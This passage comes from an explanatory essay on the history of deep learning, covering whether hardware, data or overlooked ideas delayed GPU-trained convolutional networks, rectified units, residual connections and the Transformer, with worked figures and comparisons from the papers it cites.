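| Le Cun and colleagues, 1989, second paper | 2,578 parameters | 9,840 digits, 30 passes | SPARCstation 1 workstation, 3 days | 3.4% |
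| Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2012 | 60 million parameters | 1.2 million images, 90 passes | Two GTX 580 graphics cards, 5–6 days | 18.2% (one network) |

By a count of connections, training the second digit reader took about 1.7 × 10¹¹ operations, and training AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷, 2.7 million times as many. At the speed the SPARCstation achieved in 1989, training AlexNet would have taken about 22,000 years. Hardware clearly ruled it out then, but it's less obvious when hardware stopped being the obstacle.

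### Several teams turn to graphics cards

A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws images for video games by carrying out the same simple operation on many pixels at once. A convolutional layer also repeats one operation across an image, so it should suit a GPU, but the early gains were modest. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for machine learning algorithms*, ran a simple two-layer network over three times faster on a GPU than on a Pentium 4. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, sped up convolutional networks by 3.1 to 4.1 times with a GPU. They also got a speed-up of 2.4 to 3.0 times on an ordinary processor by rewriting each convolution as a large matrix multiplication, so the GPU was only about a third faster than well-written code on an ordinary processor.

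Until 2007, programmers also had to disguise their calculations as drawing operations, as *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) explains. Once NVIDIA released its CUDA programming tools, progress was fast:

- Scherer and Behnke (2009), in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, reported training convolutional networks about a hundred times faster at the University of Bonn.
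- Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, cut the training time of a network with 100 million parameters from several weeks to about a day. It had no weight sharing, so it wasn't convolutional, but it had more parameters than AlexNet.
- A University of Toronto course report, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, described a further implementation. Its author had found no other code for two-dimensional convolution, but had heard from LeCun that students at UC Irvine claimed a hundredfold speed-up.

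Dan Cireşan and his colleagues at Schmidhuber's laboratory, IDSIA, used this speed to set records. In 2010 they trained large networks without convolution on a GPU and reached 0.35% error on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits from the 1990s. In 2011 they used convolutional networks to get the best published results on two sets of object images (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*). Later that year IDSIA won a traffic-sign recognition contest. People had an error rate of 1.19% on the test, and *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) reports that the networks made half as many errors.

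The ImageNet win is the better candidate for the demonstration at scale, because the contest covered a thousand kinds of object and the margin over older methods was wide, but if traffic signs count as a large, demanding task, the demonstration happened at IDSIA in 2011. At least five groups had reportedly put convolutional networks on GPUs by 2011, and two of them had won major contests by the end of 2012, more than thirty years after Fukushima's paper. Krizhevsky and colleagues in Toronto don't seem to have got the idea of using GPUs from IDSIA, but they cited Cireşan's papers and compared their design with his, so the two victories weren't fully independent.

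Hardware fast enough to train AlexNet had become available only shortly before. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* reports that IDSIA's 2010 GPU program ran up to 50 times faster than an ordinary processor. At a fiftieth of the speed of one GPU, a processor would have taken about 18 months to train AlexNet once, and researchers need many attempts. A rich company could have spread the work over thousands of processors some years earlier. A university group probably could not have done it until 2009 or 2010, when fast GPU code and ImageNet were both becoming available. AlexNet followed two or three years later, which is about what one would expect if compute determines when people can show that an idea works.

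AlexNet was also as large as its hardware allowed. It didn't fit in the three gigabytes of memory on one GPU, so the team split it across two. Its error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a smaller version on a single GPU. The team expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

### How good could the 1989 network have been?

Researchers in 1989 lacked more than fast computers. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the first of the two digit readers to see how much later knowledge would have helped. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the old size and used as many for training and for testing as the 1989 work had. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop instead of three days. His version misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original.

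He then improved the training methods while keeping the data and the size of the network almost exactly the same. A modern measure of error removed every mistake on the training digits but slightly increased mistakes on the test, to 87. A newer form of gradient descent reduced them to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel brought them down to 43, and adding dropout, along with rectified units, left 32. Separately, he tried giving the network about seven times as much data:

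| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Later methods | 32 errors | 24 errors |

The later methods alone removed about 60% of the errors, and more data alone removed about a third. Adding the extra data to the later methods prevented only eight more mistakes, which could be partly luck on a test of this size.

The later methods would have increased the training time in 1989 from three days to almost twelve, which was still practical. More data would have been harder to use. Karpathy's run with the old methods went through 50,000 digits 100 times, which was about 30 times as much training as the original and would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation. Digit readers in 1989 would have improved most with ideas that nobody had yet found or thought to combine.

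This counts against the claim that the ideas already existed and only lacked hardware. But Karpathy could test a change in minutes, while the same test in 1989 would have taken a workstation days. Some of these methods may have come late because experiments were so slow. Karpathy also quickly ran out of easy improvements and concluded that he would soon have needed a bigger computer, even for reading digits, a much easier task than classifying ImageNet photographs.

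### Was data the real constraint?

In an essay for the website Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that AI had mostly been waiting for good training data. He took six famous successes and compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset:

| Success | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
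| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson winning the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet, Google's ImageNet network, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| **Average** | **18.2** | **2.7** |

His arithmetic is right. He reported about eighteen years and less than three, a ratio of nearly seven, slightly more than the six he gave.

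His comparison is uneven because he dated the algorithms from early precursors but the datasets from recent versions. Watson used a copy of Wikipedia from the year before, but Wikipedia began in 2001. The Atari "dataset" was a software package that let programs play the games, and the games were about thirty years old. Counting from Wikipedia's launch and from the early 1980s would raise the average gap for datasets to about nine years. The gap for Google's translation system is zero because the company gathered the text that same year, as it would be for any team that collected its own data. Deep Blue is also an odd choice, since Sutton and most others credit its victory to massive search rather than its library of grandmaster games.

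Wissner-Gross also picked only successes, so his table can't show how often a good new dataset led to nothing. He left out hardware too. AlexNet's graphics cards had been on sale for less than two years when it won, so by his reasoning hardware was the constraint. But anything people replace every year or two will look new whenever a breakthrough happens.

Large amounts of data did not produce the breakthrough by themselves. The winner of the 2010 ImageNet contest used older methods and had an error rate of 28.2%. The best published result on the same test later improved to 25.7%, and AlexNet then got 17.0%. IDSIA's MNIST record was the reverse case, in which new hardware brought a large improvement on digits researchers had used for more than a decade. IDSIA trained on distorted copies of those digits, using compute to make up for a shortage of data.

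Still, AlexNet couldn't have worked on the older photograph collections, which typically had tens of thousands of images. It overfitted even with 1.2 million. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a single, slightly deeper network on 15 million images before training it on the contest data, which reduced the error from 18.2% to 16.6%. Averaging five ordinary networks, which takes five times the compute and no new data, reduced it to 16.4%. So by 2012, more data and more compute were helping by similar amounts.

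ImageNet doesn't fit well with the idea that people built large datasets only because computers had become able to use them, which would give compute the credit after all. According to Pinecone, a database company, ImageNet's creator, Fei-Fei Li, noticed in about 2006 that her colleagues were working on better models and neglecting data, and she thought bigger datasets that reflected the variety of the real world would help. This account is second-hand, but the timing supports it, since GPUs barely outperformed good CPU code in 2006. The web and cheap online labour, rather than faster training, made ImageNet possible.

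Text, by contrast, was plentiful, and the shortage of compute decided which methods could use it. The same was true of unlabelled images. Raina and colleagues pointed to studies in which simple language models beat more sophisticated ones only because researchers could train the simple ones on far more text. Data was a serious constraint mainly where people had to label it by hand, as they did for ImageNet.

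### The kind of hardware

Even a correct count of operations doesn't show whether a chip is suited to them. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas often succeed because they fit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks were her main example of an idea that failed to catch on for decades. An ordinary processor (CPU) is good at carrying out varied instructions one after another, but it fetches data from memory through a narrow channel. A neural network needs huge numbers of identical multiplications, so the CPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

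Researchers had been calling for parallel machines since the early 1980s, and companies built some. According to Hooker, most of those that came into use, including the Connection Machine of 1985, suited the then-popular logic-based AI. Chips designed for neural networks were too expensive to keep improving without a consumer market. People who bought graphics chips to play video games eventually paid for the development of hardware that suited neural networks.

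*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) described a network that learned to detect cats after three days of training on 16,000 CPU cores at Google. A year later, Hooker notes, another team solved the same task with only two CPU cores and four GPUs.

She goes too far in claiming that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on CPUs. Both of the 1989 digit readers had several layers and were trained on ordinary workstations, though CPUs did limit the size of networks. GPUs also didn't help much until they were fast enough, as Chellapilla's small gains in 2006 show.

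But her main point is right, and the GPU experiments support it. When Raina and colleagues multiplied two large matrices on their GPU, only 0.5% of the time went on arithmetic, and the rest went on moving data. They had to reorganise the training to keep the data on the card. Networks that used large matrices then ran up to 72 times faster than on a CPU, but networks with local connections, which need many small matrices, ran only about 10 times faster. GPUs also suited neural networks better than support vector machines, one of their main rivals. Steinkraus and colleagues had considered support vector machines and several other learning methods for GPUs, and rejected them because they needed too much access to memory.

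Leading image-recognition teams switched to convolutional networks within about two years of AlexNet, and spending on compute rose as they did. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) found that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every 20 months before deep learning, and about every six months starting sometime between 2010 and 2012. Growth sped up because people bought more hardware once large networks had begun to outperform other methods, not because hardware began improving three times as fast. The growth in compute after 2012 is therefore partly a result of the breakthrough.

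Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes this objection to Hooker, and recommends writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, partly to create a market for them. That was hardly an option for neural network researchers in the 1990s, who were too few to matter to chipmakers. It became realistic after 2012, when companies began designing chips for neural networks, but such chips favour methods that are already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware built for Transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which may be better in the long run. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs. She admits it's hard to know whether an idea like this would have succeeded on different hardware.

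## Rectified units and residual connections: cheap ideas that spread late

Rectified units and residual connections are the hardest cases for a strong version of the compute-driven view, because they needed no special hardware but still spread late. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and the residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. Each takes a line or two of code and almost no extra arithmetic, so anyone who could train a network could have tried them. Rectified units took over image recognition more than forty years after Fukushima described them, and very deep image networks made additive paths standard nearly twenty years after the first well-known network to use one.

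### How a gradient vanishes

Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit it passes through. For decades the usual unit was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that maps any input to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is at most 0.25. After ten layers the slopes alone leave at most 0.25¹⁰ of the signal, or about a millionth, so the first layers hardly learn. Larger weights could make up for this, but they also push the units towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero.

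*Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient* shows that the hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve running from −1 to 1, has a maximum slope of 1. It reaches that slope only at an input of zero. At an input of 1 the slope is 0.42, and ten such layers shrink the signal by a factor of about 6,000.

A rectified unit computes max(0, x). Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so active units don't shrink the signal passed back through them, however many there are in a row. Units with negative inputs pass nothing back, but Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) suggested in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that this does no harm as long as some units in each layer are active. The weights can still shrink the signal, so rectified units remove only one cause of the shrinking.

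A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which changes the output from F(x) to F(x) + x and the slope from F′(x) to F′(x) + 1. If F has a slope of 0.1 in each of ten layers, the signal shrinks by a factor of ten billion without the connections. With them, each layer multiplies the signal by 1.1, so it grows to about 2.6 times its original size.

### Rectified units from 1969 to 2012

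Fukushima (1969), in *Visual Feature Extraction by a Multilayered Network of Analog Threshold Elements*, simulated a layered network on a digital computer as a first step towards reading handwritten characters. Each analog threshold element outputs zero below its threshold and a value proportional to the excess above it, as a rectified unit does. Alston Householder had already used this function in a 1941 mathematical model of nerve fibres. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* traces rectification to Fukushima's networks of 1975 and 1980, which applied it to other nonlinear functions. But 1969 is a reasonable date for the first statement, because an engineer could have built the 1969 network from its description.

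Sigmoids largely replaced rectification in the 1980s. In 2000 Richard Hahnloser and colleagues argued in *Nature* that the rectifier approximates how a real neuron's firing rate depends on its input current, and that it makes recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back into themselves, more stable. Although the paper appeared in a prominent journal, it had little effect on how people trained layered networks.

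The revival came in three steps:

- In 2009 Kevin Jarrett and colleagues at New York University compared several design choices for image recognition. *Deep Feedforward Networks* quotes their conclusion that a rectifying nonlinearity was "the single most important factor" in improving performance. On small datasets it mattered more than training the hidden layers at all.
- Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, started from networks of random on-off units. They imagined replacing each unit with infinitely many copies, each a little harder to switch on than the last. The total activity of the copies is almost exactly log(1 + eˣ), a smooth curve close to max(0, x).
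- In 2011 Glorot and colleagues approached the function from neuroscience and compared it directly with the hyperbolic tangent on images.

The later papers built on the earlier ones. Nair and Hinton cited Jarrett's results and presented their own as further support, and Glorot and colleagues said they were extending Nair and Hinton's work.

The best date for the demonstration of rectified units at scale is 2012, when AlexNet used them and won the ImageNet contest, though it's hard to say how much they contributed to the win. In a passage Fleuret quotes in *Rectifiers*, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that networks with these units learned several times faster than equivalent networks with saturating units.

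Speech recognition followed a little later. Sigmoids were still the typical choice there in 2013, according to *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing* (Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues, 2013), which found that rectified units made training faster and simpler. *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Maas, Hannun and Ng, 2013) reported word error rates two percentage points lower on 300 hours of telephone conversations.

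The rectified linear unit then became so common that people forgot its origin. *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* (Agarap, 2018) tested it only in a network's final classification layer, but later papers often credited Agarap with inventing it. He eventually revised the paper to correct the error.

### From the LSTM to 152 layers

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997, after a technical report in 1995. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time. An ordinary recurrent network has to send the error back through every step, so its gradient vanishes over 100 steps much as it would in 100 layers. The LSTM avoids this with a memory cell that it updates by addition. In the usual modern form, given in *Semi-tied Units for Efficient Gating in LSTM and Highway Networks* (2018), the update for each cell is:

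new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step. The 1997 design fixed the weight on the old memory at 1, and researchers added the gate f in 1999. As long as f is near 1, the error passes back through the memory almost unchanged.

A layer in a deep network corresponds to a step in a sequence, so someone could have applied the idea to deep networks in 1997. People used shortcuts in layered networks in the 1990s, but usually as a single linear connection from input to output, which does not help the layers in between.

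Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, finally made the transfer in May 2015, and said that the LSTM had inspired it. Each layer computes

y = H(x) × T(x) + x × (1 − T(x))

where H is an ordinary layer and T is a gate that decides how much of the input to transform. They started the gates almost closed. With an initial offset of −3, for example, T is about 0.05 and the layer passes on about 95% of its input.

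The team trained plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST digits, with about the same number of parameters in both kinds. The plain networks trained well at 10 and 20 layers but much worse at 50 and 100, while the highway networks trained well at all four depths. The longer version of the paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), reported that the 100-layer highway network's training error was more than a hundred times lower than that of a plain network of similar size. A 900-layer network also showed no sign of training problems after 80 passes through its data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a 19-layer highway network reached an error rate of 7.5%, close to the best results at the time. The team did not test highway networks on ImageNet.

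A group at Microsoft Research did so in December. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) dropped the gates and added the input of each block of two or three layers to its output. The networks, called ResNets, had up to 152 layers. Six of them, with their predictions averaged, won the 2015 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 3.57% when allowed five guesses per image, compared with 6.66% for the previous year's winner.

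He and colleagues found that their plain 34-layer network had a higher error than their plain 18-layer one even on the training images, so overfitting wasn't the cause. Vanishing gradients probably weren't the cause either, because both networks used batch normalisation, a method from earlier in 2015 that rescales the signals in each layer, and the gradients were healthy when checked. The result was strange because a 34-layer network can copy an 18-layer one and have its other layers pass their inputs straight through, but training didn't find that solution. With residual connections, a layer only has to push its weights towards zero to pass its input through.

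Two details of this work suggest that a lack of computing power was not the obstacle. When He and colleagues trained the plain networks for three times as many steps, the problem remained. A single 152-layer ResNet also made fewer errors than VGG-19, a leading network from 2014, while using 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image compared with VGG-19's 19.6 billion.

The 34-layer ResNet would have been possible even earlier. Training took up to 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about seven times as many as AlexNet, based on 3.6 billion multiply-adds per image and at most 600,000 steps of 256 images. AlexNet's two graphics cards would have needed five or six weeks, assuming the network fit in their memory. That would have been slow in 2012, but the lack of batch normalisation, which hadn't been invented yet, would have been a more serious problem.

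### Were the two 2015 papers a multiple discovery?

Kaiming He and colleagues described highway networks as "concurrent" with their own work. The survey *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) also treats ResNets as an independent use of the LSTM's core idea. Independence is plausible, since two members of the Microsoft team had reported the trouble with deeper networks in an earlier paper.

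But the ResNet paper appeared seven months after *Highway Networks*. It cites the earlier paper as evidence that deeper plain networks train badly, compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of highway networks, and follows the highway team's format for reporting repeated runs. The Microsoft researchers may have had the idea before they read about highway networks, but neither paper establishes this.

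The mathematical relationship between highway networks and ResNet is also ambiguous. Srivastava and colleagues first wrote the highway layer in a general form, H(x) × T(x) + x × C(x), with separate gates for the transformed and the original input. Setting both gates to 1 gives a residual connection. In the version they tested, however, the gates always add up to 1, so a layer can't fully transform its input and fully keep it at the same time. *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) likens a skip connection with a constant weight of 1 to the LSTM's connection from its memory cell to itself. In that respect, ResNet is closer to the original LSTM than the highway network is.

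The simplification seems to have helped. On CIFAR-10, the error rate of ResNets fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110, although a 1,202-layer ResNet overfitted and had an error rate of 7.93%. The 32-layer highway network did worse than the 19-layer one, but it had only about half as many parameters.

On this evidence, one paper was the first to apply an idea from the 1990s to very deep layered networks, and the other introduced a simpler version that worked on a much harder task. They shouldn't count as a multiple discovery in the strict sense, because that requires independence.

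### Overlooked, or not yet useful?

These delays may have occurred because researchers overlooked good ideas, or because the ideas helped only once people could train deep networks on large datasets. Experiments with small networks could help distinguish these explanations. If researchers overlooked an idea, it should beat the older method even in networks of the size they were already training. If the idea needed scale, the two methods should perform about equally in small networks and differ more in larger ones.

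| Test | Error with older design | Error with newer design |
|---|---|---|
| Toy photographs, one hidden layer (Nair and Hinton) | 23.0% | 17.8% |
| MNIST digits, three hidden layers (Glorot and colleagues) | 1.57% | 1.43% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, three hidden layers (Glorot and colleagues) | 52.62% | 50.86% |
| Distorted characters, three hidden layers (Glorot and colleagues) | 36.46% | 32.64% |
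| ImageNet, 18 layers, one guess (He and colleagues) | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| ImageNet, 34 layers, one guess (He and colleagues) | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The first four rows test rectified units and the last two test residual connections.

Rectified units performed better even with a single hidden layer, where there is no long chain of slopes to make the gradient vanish, so they were useful without deep networks. Nair and Hinton's network had about eight million weights, and one pass through its 233,000 training examples took about 10¹³ operations. A good PC in 2004, when the toy photographs came out, could probably have done that in a few hours. Rectified units didn't require huge datasets either. In Jarrett's 2009 experiments on a similar set of toys, a related rectifier, combined with a step that evened out local contrast, helped most when labelled images were scarce. With all 24,300 training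 images, the combination reduced the error only from 6.9% to 5.6%.

However, someone who tried rectified units in 2000 could easily have seen no reason to switch from sigmoids. *Deep Feedforward Networks* suggests that sigmoids may have won in the 1980s because they work better in very small networks. This makes sense, because a rectified unit whose input is negative for every example gets no gradient and stops learning, and losing one matters more in a network with six hidden units than in one with a thousand. The advantage of rectified units may also grow with depth. According to a course summary of *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, each added layer helped Maas's rectified speech networks more than it helped the sigmoid ones. On MNIST, the test nearly everyone used, the gain from rectified units was 14 digits in 10,000.

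Still, most of the delay after about 2000 looks like neglect. *Deep Feedforward Networks* attributes this to a "somewhat superstitious belief" that a unit's activation function must have no corners, because the slope is undefined there. Nair and Hinton just set the slope at the corner to zero. To test whether the corner hurt training, Glorot and colleagues compared the rectifier with a smooth version. Without pre-training, the smooth version did worse on all four of their datasets.

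Researchers also had another remedy. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) reported that deep networks apparently hadn't been trained successfully before 2006, and that the successes since then had all relied on new ways of initialising or training them. The best known was unsupervised pre-training, which first trains each layer on unlabelled data and takes a lot of extra computation. Glorot and colleagues then found that rectified networks did about as well without it when they had plenty of labelled data. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), written in 2011 but not published then, described similar findings for convolutional networks. For several years, then, researchers used extra computing power on a problem that a one-line change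 could largely have solved, so a shortage of computing power doesn't easily explain why that change spread late.

Residual connections fit the other explanation better. At 18 layers they made training faster but hardly changed the final error, and at 34 layers they reduced it by 3.5 percentage points. Researchers could have seen their effect on training much earlier. One of the highway team's 50-layer digit networks needed about 10¹¹ operations per pass through MNIST. At 50 million operations a second, a reasonable guess for a workstation in the late 1990s, a hundred passes would have taken between two and three days.

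But a researcher who ran this experiment in 1998 would have had little use for the result. The 100-layer highway network trained only about as well as a plain 10-layer network, so the method made it possible to train very deep networks but showed no advantage in using them. Greater depth proved useful on ImageNet, where the leading networks had 16 to 30 layers by 2015, and people who tried to go deeper ran into the problem that residual connections solve. Computing power influenced the date indirectly, by making networks of that depth worth training.

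### Are more such ideas waiting in the literature?

Some people conclude from cases like these that breakthroughs as important as the Transformer have probably already been published and half-forgotten. If so, an automated researcher of modest ability could find them by reading little-cited papers and testing combinations of old ideas. Rectified units are the best evidence for this view. They had been published in *Nature*, they took minutes to program, and a small experiment could show that they helped.

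But these examples come from looking back at ideas that worked, so they don't show how many papers a search would have to go through for each success. Nobody has counted the equally old and obscure ideas that would fail. Old ideas may also need newer ones to work well, as the deepest ResNets relied on batch normalisation. And a search that used little compute would tend to miss methods that help only at scale. If someone had tried highway layers in a ten-layer digit reader in 1998, they would probably have found no improvement in the final result and moved on.

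## Attention and the Transformer: an advantage that grows with scale

The Transformer, the network design behind GPT-4 and most other current language models, spread much faster than rectified units or residual connections. Researchers at Google described it in June 2017 in a paper that also showed it beating the best translation systems. Within about three years, nearly all leading language models used it.

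The Transformer is also the best-studied candidate for a scale-dependent innovation, meaning one whose compute-equivalent gain grows as people use more compute. This gain, the usual measure of a method's benefit, is the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. The Transformer's gain over older networks seems to have been modest in tiny models and very large in today's, although the figures for large models are extrapolated.

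### How attention works

Attention lets a network draw on other words while it processes one word, and weight each of them by its relevance. For every word, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. It compares the word's query with the keys of all the words, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, wrote this as

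Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per word, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ multiplies every query by every key, and softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Keys with many entries tend to produce large scores, so the formula divides the scores by √d before applying softmax. Otherwise, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word and leave almost no gradient to learn from.

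Take the sentence "the dog barked" and suppose that each key, query and value is a single number. If the query for "barked" is 1, the calculation is:

| Word | Key | Score (query × key) | e to the power of the score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 5 |
| barked | 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 3 |

The output for "barked" is 0.09 × 1 + 0.67 × 5 + 0.24 × 3, or about 4.15. Most of it comes from "dog", so the network's representation of "barked" now includes information about what barked. The network computes the keys, queries and values by multiplying each word's numbers by three tables of weights, which it learns by backpropagation.

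In the original Transformer, each key had 64 numbers, and every attention layer did the calculation eight times in parallel with different weights. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position.

A recurrent network, such as the LSTM, has to read a text in order, because its state after the tenth word depends on its state after the ninth. A 1,000-word text therefore takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many processors are available. During training the whole text is already known, so a Transformer can calculate all the queries, keys and values at once and compare them in one large matrix multiplication, which is the kind of work GPUs do best. A Transformer also connects any two words directly, so the error doesn't have to pass back through hundreds of steps. It still has to generate new text one word at a time.

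The drawback is that self-attention compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. For n words and d numbers per word, self-attention takes about n² × d operations and a recurrent layer about n × d². With a 50-word sentence and the original model's 512 numbers per word, self-attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer. It loses this advantage when the text is longer than 512 words.

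### From translation to the Transformer

The first statement of attention in its modern form came from machine translation. Neural translation systems of the time used one recurrent network to compress a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and another to turn that list into a sentence in the other language. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the list was a bottleneck for long sentences. They kept a separate list for every input word, and the second network calculated how much weight to give each list for each word it produced.

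This raised their English-to-French score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The standard version took about five days to train, and longer training raised the score to 28.5. Moses, an older phrase-based system, scored 33.3, but the network did slightly better on sentences that contained only words in its vocabulary, scoring 36.2 to Moses's 35.6.

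Over the next three years, researchers applied attention within a single text, which is called self-attention, and began to remove the recurrent network:

- Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, gave an LSTM a separate memory slot for each word and used attention to read from them. Trained on about a million words, a one-layer version reduced perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is hesitating between, from 115 to 108.
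- Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, left out recurrence altogether. Their network judged whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It matched the 86.3% accuracy of Cheng's best network with about a ninth of the parameters, and adding self-attention raised this to 86.8%. They called the design "trivially parallelizable".
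- Lin, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding*, used self-attention to summarise sentences, and reported significant gains on three tasks.

The Transformer followed three months after Lin's paper. It was the first system to translate with self-attention and without recurrence or convolution. It also depended on residual connections around every sub-layer, rectified units and dropout, which were all recent ideas.

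In English-to-German translation, the larger of two Transformers scored 28.4, compared with 26.4 for the best earlier system, a combination of several networks. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 after twelve hours of training on eight GPUs, using less than a twentieth of the earlier system's training compute. In English-to-French translation, the smaller model scored lower than competing systems, but the larger one set a record for a single model after three and a half days of training. The Transformer was therefore first described and shown to work at scale on the same date.

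These papers aren't a multiple discovery in the strict sense, because they built on one another. Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-author of Parikh's paper, also proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention in the Transformer project. But other people had the same goal. Vaswani and colleagues listed three earlier designs that used convolution to process all the words at once, and *Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) cites another 2017 network, DiSAN, that used self-attention without recurrence or convolution. Many people were trying to make language models suit GPUs, and more than one team could probably have succeeded.

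Hardware doesn't seem to have determined the exact year the Transformer appeared. Training the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, about as many as training the 34-layer ResNet, so the two graphics cards used for AlexNet could have done it in five or six weeks. Finding the design took many more runs, though, and the computation they required is a better argument that hardware mattered. Attention and residual connections didn't arrive in their modern forms until 2014 and 2015, so the wait for ideas mattered at least as much as the wait for faster chips.

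The Transformer spread quickly after that. In 2018 OpenAI trained one, GPT, to predict the next word of a text, and Google trained another, BERT, to fill in missing words. Researchers could then adapt both to many language tasks with little extra training. GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). By the usual rule, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, some 14,000 times as many as for the larger Transformer of 2017. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) describes the Transformer as the dominant approach to language processing.

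### Did fast weight programmers come first?

Schmidhuber argues that he published a kind of Transformer in 1991. In his fast weight programmer, a slow network learned by gradient descent to change the weights of a fast one while it read a sequence. The fast weights served as short-term memory.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed how close this is to attention. Without the softmax, the output for a word is the sum of each value multiplied by its score. In the example, this is 1 × 0 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13. Each score is a key multiplied by the query, so the query can be taken out of the sum:

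v₁(k₁q) + v₂(k₂q) + v₃(k₃q) = (v₁k₁ + v₂k₂ + v₃k₃)q

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the program can build it up one word at a time. It is 0 after "the", 10 after "dog" and 13 after "barked", and multiplying it by the query of 1 gives 13 again. With longer keys and values, the running total is a table of numbers, W, and the rule for updating it is

new W = old W + v kᵀ

Schmidhuber's slow network used this rule to change the fast weights in 1991, apart from an activation function applied to the result. People now call the method linear attention because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than the square of the length.

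The equivalence is real and mathematically simple, but it covers only part of the Transformer. The 1991 network had no softmax and used the input itself as the query. Its memory also had a fixed size. Schlag and colleagues point out that if each key has 64 numbers, the memory can hold at most 64 items without mixing them up. An ordinary Transformer avoids this limit by keeping every key and value, so its memory grows with the text.

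So 1991 is a good date for the first statement of linear attention, but not of the Transformer. *Five Months in Munich*, by the blogger akmaier, similarly credits the 1991 work with the core calculation and the 2017 team with a combination of parts that worked well on large amounts of real text. Schmidhuber himself was one of the three people who proved the equivalence, but anyone can check the algebra.

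There is less evidence about why the idea went unused. Computing was very expensive in 1991, and little digital text was available. But linear attention is most useful when texts are so long that ordinary attention requires too much computation, and nobody had that problem before ordinary attention was widely used. *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* now counts fast weight programmers as an established family of language-model designs, which suggests that people found a use for the 1991 idea only after the Transformer created a need for it.

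### How much better than an LSTM?

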